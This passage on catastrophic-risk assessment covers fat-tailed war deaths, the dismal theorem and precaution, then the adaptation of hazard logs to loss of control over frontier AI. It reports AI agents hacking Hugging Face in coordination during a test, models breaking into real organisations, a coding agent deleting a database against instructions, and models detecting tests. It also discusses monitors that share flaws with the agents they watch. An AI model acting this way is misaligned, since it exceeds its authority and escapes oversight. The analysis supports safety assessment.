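War deaths behave like the third pattern. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) analyzes 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. On the fitted curve, a war ten times as deadly is only four to five times rarer. Without an upper limit, the average death toll would be infinite, because each tenfold increase in deaths would add more to the average than the last. But a war cannot kill more than the world's population, which was 7.2 billion in 2015. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that 7.2 billion became infinity, fitted the curve, and converted the result back.

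For wars that killed at least 145,000 people, with the death tolls of older wars scaled up to today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths. The estimated true average is 36.9 million, about twice as high. This ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.9 with other thresholds, and from 1.6 to 7.5 without the scaling. In a later version of the study, in Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), the ratio is three or more.

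A record usually understates this kind of average because it is too short to contain the worst events. Suppose a disaster that kills a million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The true average is 1,000 deaths per year, but a century of records has a 90 per cent chance of showing none. For wars, the fitted curve implies that about 60 per cent of the true average comes from conflicts that would kill more than 19 per cent of humanity, a larger share than any war in the data killed.

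Old death tolls are unreliable. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. Even so, when Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger wars, the curve still implied an infinite average in more than 99 per cent of trials. The extrapolation is a more serious weakness, because most of the corrected average depends on assuming that a curve fitted to past wars also describes wars several times worse. The record's average is therefore very probably too low, but the size of the error is much less certain.

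### Extending the limits to everybody

A hazard with a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing everybody at once would still meet HSE's limit for each member of the public.

F–N lines are stricter. The British line, extended from 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000, is 0.01/N per year, and the Dutch line is 0.001/N². For 8 billion deaths they give

0.01 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² per year,

0.001 ÷ (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year.

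This arithmetic is illustrative, since neither country designed its line for extinction. The lines differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at extinction, so the answer depends almost entirely on a slope that people chose with much smaller accidents in mind.

No evidence could show that an activity meets either figure. By the rule of three, showing that it meets even the British figure would take 2.4 trillion years without a disaster, over 170 times the age of the universe. A theoretical argument would avoid the wait, but by Ord's formula, the risk added by possible flaws in the argument would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹².

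Both lines also treat extinction as 8 billion separate deaths. On the British line, extinction has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths per year, the same as an accident that kills one person once a century. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because it also leaves no future.

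### The dismal theorem

Economists usually assess a policy by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that this sum can grow without limit when nobody knows how bad the outcome could be. He called this the *dismal theorem*.

Its first step concerns probability. Suppose an analyst has ten observations of something that follows a bell curve, and wants the chance of a result six standard deviations below the average. If the analyst knew the curve's width, the chance would be about one in a billion. But ten observations give only an estimate of the width, and the true curve may be wider. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance to roughly one in 10,000. More data would bring the two figures closer together at six standard deviations, but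 further out they would still differ enormously.

The second step is to value the harm. An extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and in many economic models its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Weitzman's model, this value grows exponentially with the size of the disaster, while the probability falls only as a power of the size. In an invented example, if a disaster of size s had a probability of s⁻¹⁰ and a harm of eˢ (e is about 2.7), their product would be about 0.000002 at s = 10 and 53,000 at s = 50. An analyst who considered only sizes up to 10 would wrongly conclude that larger disasters hardly mattered.

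To get a finite answer, the analyst has to assume a worst possible loss. Weitzman derives it from what a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end, much as HSE uses a value for preventing a fatality. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the analysis must include losses of up to 99 per cent of consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the limit is 99.9 per cent. The result keeps increasing with this value, however much data the analyst has.

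William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who used his climate models to recommend gradual cuts in emissions, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. It requires both a very heavy tail and a harm that grows without bound, and he thought the second assumption absurd. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that a society that accepted this assumption would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

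He also examined falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail was heavy, but the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as economists usually assume. This evidence is weaker than it looks because other countries could trade with a country in a slump or send it aid. The record also contains no global collapse, just as the war record contains no war that killed a fifth of humanity.

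Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that the problem remains even if an analyst removes the infinity by capping the harm or cutting off the tail. The result is still a very large number, and it depends on where the analyst sets the limit.

Nordhaus's earthquake example offers a practical check. A planner works out how far from a fault to allow building, first for the earthquake expected once in 100 years, then for the one expected once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the distance levels off, the planner can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, there is no best distance, and the planner needs some other way to decide.

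### Whether to ignore small probabilities

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has a similar problem even with finite losses. At HSE's 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death, 8 billion deaths would be valued at about £10.7 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million yearly risk of that loss would be worth £10.7 billion a year, while removing a one-in-a-billion risk would be worth £10.7 million. Assessors may not have enough evidence to tell the two probabilities apart, yet the higher one justifies a thousand times as much spending.

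A Homeland Security Newswire article on AI policy objects that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. It recommends assessing likelihood separately from consequence, as physicists did before the Trinity test. That is good advice where the science is understood well enough to estimate the likelihood, but elsewhere it still leaves the analyst without a probability.

Many analysts drop outcomes below some cut-off probability. Weitzman calls this "arbitrary and problematic" because it turns a small, uncertain probability into a precise zero. A cut-off also allows any number of activities that each carry a risk just below it. But Weitzman does not claim to know how much caution his theorem justifies, and he asks whether people who took it too literally would "freeze all progress".

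### Banning the risk of ruin

Taleb and colleagues reject cost-benefit analysis for activities that risk *ruin*, by which they mean irreversible damage that spreads through a whole system. They would require an activity's proposers to show with near-certainty that it is safe, or to change it so that ruin is impossible. They accept cost-benefit analysis for local, recoverable harm.

One argument against accepting a small risk of ruin is that such risks add up. A society that accepts one because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. If the yearly risk is a constant p, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

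| Risk per year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% |

Over a long enough period, any constant risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain, but a falling risk need not. If a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 halved every ten years, the total probability of ruin would never exceed about 1.5 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest against risks that nobody is reducing.

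A ban also requires somebody to decide which activities risk ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops but not nuclear energy. Weitzman, who also worried about extreme outcomes, considered a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely, since nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. Under the ban no benefit can outweigh a risk of ruin, so this disputed judgement alone determines whether an activity is allowed.

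The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks of their own. Stopping nuclear power may mean burning more coal, and stopping modified crops may mean less food. A principle that forbids every risky course would therefore forbid these bans too. Taleb and colleagues can answer that humanity can recover from hunger, however terrible, but not from ruin. This answer fails when both choices risk ruin. A system for deflecting asteroids could save humanity, but the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that somebody could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

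### One irreversible choice

Suppose a government can release a self-spreading organism that would wipe out a crop pest, but nobody could recall it. The government could instead spend ten years testing the organism in confinement, which would reveal any danger. The values below are invented.

| Option | If the organism is harmless | If it is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000,000 |
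| Test, then release if safe | 60 | −10 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

A minister who compares expected values should release the organism now if the chance of ruin is below about 1 in 25,000, and otherwise test it. This threshold is little help if the experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. A minister who follows Taleb and colleagues would refuse immediate release whatever the estimates, and allow a later release only if tests made safety nearly certain.

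*Minimax regret*, a rule that the American statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. The largest possible regret is 1,000,000 for immediate release, 100 for never releasing and 40 for testing, so the minister would choose testing, which has the smallest.

The rule's drawback is that it counts every scenario on the list fully, however far-fetched. Suppose somebody adds a case in which the pest causes a famine within ten years, with a loss of 1,000,000 unless the government releases the organism now. All three options then have a worst regret of about 1,000,000, and the rule cannot separate them. The minister has to decide whether the famine is plausible enough to include, which is a judgement about probability.

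*Robust decision making* looks for the conditions in which a plan would fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run the plan through thousands of computer-generated scenarios, find what the failures have in common, and revise the plan. Here they might find that release goes badly in scenarios where the organism keeps spreading, and advise the minister to ask for a version that dies out after a few generations, which would make the choice reversible.

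The method tends to favour plans that people can start cautiously and correct later, so it helps less when correction is slow. By Weitzman's rough figures, about 70 per cent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after ten years, and 20 per cent after a thousand. The scenarios also come from a model, and if the people who wrote it missed a way for the organism to survive, a plan can pass every scenario and still end in ruin.

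## Recording loss of control over AI as a hazard

*Frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, combines most of the difficulties described so far. Its operating record is short, its designers cannot fully explain how it works, and some researchers think the worst accident could kill everyone. Many of these models now work as *agents*, which are given a goal and carry out a series of steps on their own, such as writing and running programs, searching the web or buying things. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop such a system.

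Strictly speaking, a hazard log should list loss of control as a mishap, and the hazard is whatever makes it possible. For the chlorine tank, the hazard was poisonous gas under pressure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of work by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes a close equivalent that it calls a "state of vulnerability". A society is in this state when at least one AI system has enough ability, access and permission that a single malfunction could start a disaster. The malfunction could be an ordinary fault or misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A society can be in this state before anything has gone wrong, just as a full tank is hazardous before it leaks.

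### Degrees of loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe an event must be to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In the full Apollo report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) test both definitions on a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing. The EU definition, read literally, covers this event, but the Safety Report's definition does not, because people regained control easily.

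The Apollo researchers looked at 130 publications and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt.

| Degree | Outcome | Lower boundary | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easily contained | None | 0 |
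| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | About $1.4 billion in losses | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to humanity as a whole, such as extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

The $1.4 billion figure is the US government's 2011 threshold for counting a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control, and they describe their boundaries as approximate. The cheapest of the twelve scenarios would cost about $30 billion, so the literature they surveyed provides little information about accidents just above the threshold.

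A log cannot adopt this scale unchanged, because the researchers used one estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. An agent that had copied itself to computers nobody could reach, but had not yet done any damage, would therefore rank as a deviation. A $2 billion accident that someone stopped within an hour by switching off a server would rank as bounded loss of control. The researchers partly recognise the problem when they call loss of control a "creeping" threat whose start may be hard to identify. It is safer to record an event's economic damage in one field and whether people can still stop the system in another.

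### Khlaaf's log for a model that wrote code

OpenAI made the first detailed attempt to adapt a hazard log to this kind of model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) assessed Codex, an early model that turned written requests into computer code. Engineers usually know roughly how a new machine works and fails, but nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested what it could do before listing its hazards.

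They kept the four severity categories and five probability levels of the US military standard but adapted them to software that produces words and code. The "critical" category, for example, now included manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that might put several people in hospital, as well as serious errors affecting many people. They could not always obtain figures for probability, so they chose levels using verbal descriptions.

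Some of their entries show how much depended on those choices. One concerned code with security flaws, which Codex tended to produce when the user's own code contained mistakes. Its initial score was 2B, which required stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately. After measures such as automatic checks and clearer documentation, the score became 2C, which senior managers could accept. An entry on biased code moved between the same two scores. In both cases, the difference between stopping and continuing was one step of probability, which Khlaaf and colleagues assigned without a count of events.

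The third entry covered people using Codex to help build weapons or other safety-critical systems. It started at 1E (catastrophic but improbable) because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. Measures including limits on how fast anyone could use the model lowered the score to 3E. This is odd because the new score reduces the severity from death to injury, whereas limiting use should make a death less likely. The change also made no practical difference, because both scores allowed the risk to be accepted after a management review.

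The "improbable" rating relied on Codex's limitations, such as its difficulty keeping track of four or more related variables. The researchers warned that this risk might grow as models improved. An entry of this kind therefore has to be reopened for every new model.

### Looking for unsafe commands

A list of failing parts also misses accidents in which every part works as designed. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a matter of who controls what. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an imagined AI company that uses an agent for its own research.

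Analysts using this method first decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, including managers, safety staff, monitoring software and the agent itself, and of the information each receives in return. Next they ask four questions about each command, one for each way it could be unsafe. Finally they work out what could cause each unsafe command. Here are the four questions for the command to shut the agent down.

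| Question | Unsafe version |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the command? | The agent carries on while it is sending secrets out of the company |
| What if somebody gives it wrongly? | Staff shut the agent down although nothing has happened |
| What if the timing is wrong? | Staff see the problem but wait before acting |
| What if it lasts too long or too short a time? | The agent stays off long after staff have fixed the fault |

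In the third row, staff might wait because an important project is nearly finished, because they believe closer monitoring will be enough, or because they have no authority to overrule the research managers. None of these causes is a fault in the software. In another scenario, a program sends a command to clear the agent's memory, but nothing confirms that the memory has been cleared. A valve light misled operators at Three Mile Island in the same way, because it indicated the command to close the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

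These questions apply to commands in the way that HAZOP's guide words apply to flows and pressures. There is some evidence that the method is worth the effort. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The evidence for AI is weaker. The AI analysis was based on a published sketch of a company's safeguards, not a real company, and nobody compared its findings with those of another method. It also gives no probabilities. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide when there are few data and the harm could be severe. This is reasonable, but it still leaves the hazard log without an entry for likelihood.

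### Pathways and a longer harm scale

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, do try to fill that field. They explain that an ordinary fault tree will not work because a neural network has no separate parts, like pumps, whose failure rates engineers could measure. It can also fail in ways its designers never considered, and its behaviour changes whenever they retrain it.

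Their assessors therefore start from four kinds of feature:

- *capabilities*, such as planning
- *domain knowledge*, such as biochemistry
- *affordances*, meaning what the system can reach and use, such as the internet
- *impact domains*, the parts of life where harm could occur

For each feature, the assessors ask what could go wrong if that feature were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm a model causes through incompetence, such as misreading an instruction, and harm it causes by skillfully doing something nobody wanted.

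They then trace a pathway with six elements. One might begin with an agent's internet access (the source) and continue with the agent exceeding its privileges (the first hazard). Unauthorised commands might reach an industrial control system (an intermediate step). If many sites used the same model, the fault could occur at all of them (a *propagation operator*, the researchers' term for how a risk spreads or grows). Somebody or something could then take control of a power grid (the final hazard), harming society's infrastructure (the impact domain). Assessors can work along the pathway in either direction, much as they would with an event tree or a fault tree.

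The harm scale has six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. It addresses one of the worst faults of the military matrix, which ranked a million-death accident with a probability just under one in a million below a one-death accident with a probability of two in a million. On Wisakanto and colleagues' scale of 0 to 9, the first accident scores 3 and the second scores 0.

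The scale has a gap at the lowest probabilities. Its levels decrease by factors of ten to 1 in 100 million, and the only level below that is for probabilities under 1 in a trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of 500 million deaths therefore fits no level, and an assessor would have to choose between a score of 6 and a score of 0.

When assessors disagree, the method uses the highest estimate that remains after they discuss it, and the final report gives the highest score for each group of features. Averaging therefore cannot hide a serious hazard. But a group with ten hazards that each score 5 still gets a 5, so the report does not show their combined risk. When the researchers described the tool for this method, it was an early version in its first user tests, and they gave no figures on how closely separate teams agree.

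### The incidents of 2026

By the summer of 2026, assessors could base log entries on a real case instead of imagined ones. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other people, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

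Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest case was in April. In one case, a model's harmful software ran on 15 systems. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

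People regained control each time, so none of these incidents was loss of control in Apollo's stricter senses. But they do look like precursors, because in each reported break-in a system acted on computers it had no authority to access, which is one step towards an agent that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues suggest that some contained events may be "canaries in the coal mine".

The comparison with nuclear precursors is weaker at the next step, which is judging how close an incident came to catastrophe. NRC analysts can work this out for a core meltdown using a model of the plant. Nobody has a tested model of how an AI agent's break-in leads to a catastrophe, so analysts cannot say whether the attack on Hugging Face was closer to the candle fire at Browns Ferry or to a minor fault.

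### Whether they were artefacts of testing

A sceptic can reasonably say that we learn more about the tests than about the models from these events. The testers had asked some of the agents to hack. In Anthropic's cases, staff had also set the boundaries wrongly, so a model that attacked a real company may have been carrying out its assigned task against the wrong target. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have been trying to get a better score, and we need not suppose that they were trying to gain freedom. On this view, the remedy is to build better test environments.

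Better environments would help, but whether an event belongs in the log depends on whether a system acted outside its authorised scope and whether the barriers held, not on motive. The stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse was a warning even though no motive was involved. In July the barriers did not hold, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target. Some cases also happened outside tests. The agent that wiped the database was doing ordinary work for a customer, as was OpenAI's shopping agent Operator when it bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

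The sceptic has a stronger point about rates. Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for that test is probably between 4 and 15 per cent. But testers choose situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in everyday use could be far lower. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that capable models can detect when they are being tested and adapt, so for some kinds of behaviour the everyday rate could also be higher than tests suggest.

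### One entry, filled in

The following example entry is for an invented software company that uses an AI agent to repair its code about 200 times a day. In one of 500 test runs on a copy of the company's systems, the agent deleted data worth several hundred thousand dollars. The entry covers one year of use and takes its codes from the US military matrix.

| Field | Illustrative entry | What supports it |
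|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent with access to company code and the internet acts outside its authorised scope | Access records; events elsewhere |
| System and version | Model build, tools, permissions and internet filter, all as of 1 October | Company records |
| Mishap A | The agent deletes company data, and staff stop it | Rehearsals; a similar event in ordinary use |
| Mishap B | The agent goes on operating on outside systems, nobody can stop it, and people die | Published scenarios only |
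| Initial risk | A: 3A, Serious. B: severity 1, probability unknown | A: rehearsals and the value of the data. B: judgement |
| Target risk | A: 3C, Medium. B: none set | Company policy |
| Measures identified | Remove internet access; remove the right to delete; add a monitor and an automatic stop; instruct the agent to stay in scope | Design documents |
| Measures selected | All except removing internet access | Minutes of the decision |
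| Links | The monitor uses the same model as the agent | Design documents |
| Status | Open | Log |
| Verification | Deletion blocked and automatic stop works, both tested. Monitor tested only on known kinds of misbehaviour | Test results, in part |
| Risk acceptance | None yet | No signature |

Most of the fields are easy to fill. Even the probability of mishap A is fairly reliable, although it comes from a single event. At one deletion per 500 tasks, the company should expect about 146 deletions a year. If the true rate were a thousand times lower, the chance of at least one deletion a year would still be about 14 per cent, which is high enough for "Frequent".

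The target for mishap A is much harder to verify. To reach level C, the yearly chance of the mishap must be below one in a hundred, or about one in 7 million per task. By the rule of three, the company would need some 22 million rehearsals without a deletion, equal to about 300 years of normal use. It can avoid most of that testing by removing the agent's permission to delete and then checking that the computer blocks the command. Stix and colleagues recommend this kind of measure because nobody has to predict what the agent will try to do.

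ISO/IEC's order of safety measures applies to loss of control over AI with little change. Removing a permission is safe design, and a monitor or an automatic stop is a protective device. An instruction to the agent is closer to a warning sign. The coding agent that wiped the database had received such an instruction.

The company cannot tell from its evidence how probable Mishap B is, so it cannot assign a risk level or tell who has the authority to accept the risk. If the probability is at least one in a thousand, the risk is High, and under the Pentagon's rules only the most senior acquisition official could accept it. If it is below one in a million, the risk is Medium and a programme manager could accept it. Leaving the probability field empty is still more honest than entering "Improbable" on the grounds that nothing has happened, an inference Haddon-Cave criticised in the Nimrod's safety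 case.

### What strains the log

The entry describes one version of the agent. The agent could behave differently with a new model, even under the same permissions, or with a new tool. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore require assessors to record the exact release and state whether the assessment covers a single build, a family of versions or a whole product line. A broad scope saves work, but the person who signs off must accept the risk from models that do not exist yet. With a narrow scope, the record of safe use starts again at each release, as it does for flight software.

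The entry also covers only one use, but the model's developer may have millions of customers who use the model to write letters, trade shares or run laboratory equipment. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and methods for predicting misuse are immature because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. An AI developer and its customers could keep separate logs, as NHS software makers and hospitals do, and hazards that come from local permissions would naturally belong in the customer's log. Neither log would easily capture what happens when thousands of customers' agents interact.

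Safeguards may fail together, so the illustrative entry has a field for links. In the company that Mylius analysed, one of the monitors was a second copy of the agent it watched. Suppose an agent acts outside its scope in one task out of 100, and the monitor misses one bad act in 100. If the two failures were independent, a bad act would get through once in 10,000 tasks. If the flaw that caused the bad act also made the monitor miss it half the time, one would get through about once in 200 tasks. A monitor from another developer would probably share fewer flaws with the agent, though it might have been trained on much of the same text. The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that agents can fail together, since more than half of the 1,200 agents joined in. Assessors cannot treat copies of one model as independent, either as safeguards or as possible sources of failure.

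Finally, the log depends on other organizations' incident reports, which are patchy. American nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, but AI companies have mostly chosen what to disclose and when. At Anthropic, more than three months could pass between a break-in and its publication. California's Senate Bill 53 has begun to change this by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. Even complete reports would give only the number of incidents. To calculate a rate, an assessor also needs to know how many tasks the agents carried out without an incident.

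## Estimating how likely loss of control is

The software company in the last example left one probability blank in its hazard log, the chance that nobody could stop its agent and people would die. Published estimates of the chance of such an event this century range from about one in a thousand to one in two. Some come from surveys, and others from multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster. Developers can also estimate the probability of the first step by counting how often their models misbehave in tests.

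### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

In 2023 AI Impacts, an American research project, surveyed 2,778 scientists who had published peer-reviewed work on AI, Gizmodo reported. According to DailyAI, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

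The Manifold prediction market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces one of the survey questions. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The question sets no deadline. It also doesn't specify a cause, so a researcher who feared a dictator armed with AI could give the same answer as one who feared that AI systems would escape human control.

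The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict, defines the event and sets a deadline in its forecasting questions. In 2022 it held a tournament for specialists in threats to humanity and for *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-term political questions. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the results. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It then surveyed a standing panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

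Individual researchers have also given estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, posted his in September 2026, and Tim Harford quoted it in the *Financial Times*. Paul Christiano, former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave his in that year's Hinton Lectures.

| Who | Event | Deadline or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
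| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% |
| Worried group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
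| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everybody | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI systems take over | If developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

The group figures are medians. Only Christiano's number is for loss of control itself. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody able to stop them, even if everyone survives. The institute counts deaths, so its figures leave out takeovers in which nobody dies and might include a war fought with AI weapons that people controlled throughout. Hubinger's event is much narrower than the institute's because it requires everyone to die, yet his probability for one decade is at least twice the panel's for the rest of the century.

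Christiano's figure is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if developers take the fastest route. He hopes the real probability is much lower than a coin flip, since developers will not take that route, but he still sees a high risk of a takeover within three years. He says any figure is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events to derive one from.

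The 2023 estimates of the worried and sceptical groups differed by a factor of 167 on the same question. Some of that gap came from the definition, which required a collapse to last a million years. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60 per cent of humanity dying within five years, the worried group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptical group's was 1 per cent, a factor of 32. Estimates from different years are also hard to compare. The experts' median probability of a death toll of 10 per cent was 12 per cent in 2022 and 5 per cent in 2026. AI had become far more capable by then, but the experts were different people.

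None of these figures can go directly into the software company's log, because they cover all AI worldwide and the log covers one agent for one year. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the worried group's 20 per cent is about 3 in 1,000 per year, which is High on the US military matrix. The sceptics' 0.12 per cent is about 16 in a million per year, which is Serious. If a million companies ran agents and shared the risk equally, each could enter "Improbable" and rate its risk Medium, whichever group was right. Splitting the hazard among many entries lowers the risk rating, as it did for a fatal accident with ten causes.

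### Smaller disasters

Forecasters are less divided about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the general public 35 per cent. If such an event does happen, experts saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 15 per cent by that date.

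A survey with a much higher threshold for deaths produced higher estimates. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts answered in three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons.

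If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the other panel's 15 per cent. The risks surely overlap, and slow damage to democracy would count in one survey but not the other. People who rate 24 risks one at a time may also not check the overall probability their answers imply.

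### Why a good record proves little here

Tournament organisers commonly score a forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance, another gives it 0.01 per cent, and it does not happen, the first scores 0.0001 and the second almost zero. On an everyday question about an event that happens, a forecaster who said 60 per cent scores 0.16 and one who said 70 per cent scores 0.09, a gap about 700 times as large as the one between the two catastrophe forecasts. A forecaster could therefore overstate every tiny risk a hundredfold and still win the tournament.

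A better test would be to collect many events to which the same person gave a tiny probability. But to confirm that events rated at 0.1 per cent happen no more often than that, the rule of three requires about 3,000 such events, none of which occurred. The events would also need to resemble loss of control, and the same requirement limits Cooke's calibration questions for experts.

Forecasters' record on AI itself is discouraging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from that summer, when leading forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium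 Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during the year.

An error about the speed of progress need not cause an equally large error about risk. The panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent with slow progress, 5 per cent with rapid progress and 2 per cent overall. If they had badly underestimated the chance of rapid progress, correcting this could raise their overall estimate to 5 per cent at most. The speed of progress makes a proportionally larger difference to near-term risk. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress, more than twelve times as high.

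### Asking AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Each week, every model runs its own web searches, reads the results and submits its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The published figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

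| AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | AI models, 10 September 2026 | Panel experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Less than two weeks later, Harford gave their figure for 2050 as under 5 per cent. If both numbers are right, the forecast for an event up to 24 years away fell by at least a sixth in that time.

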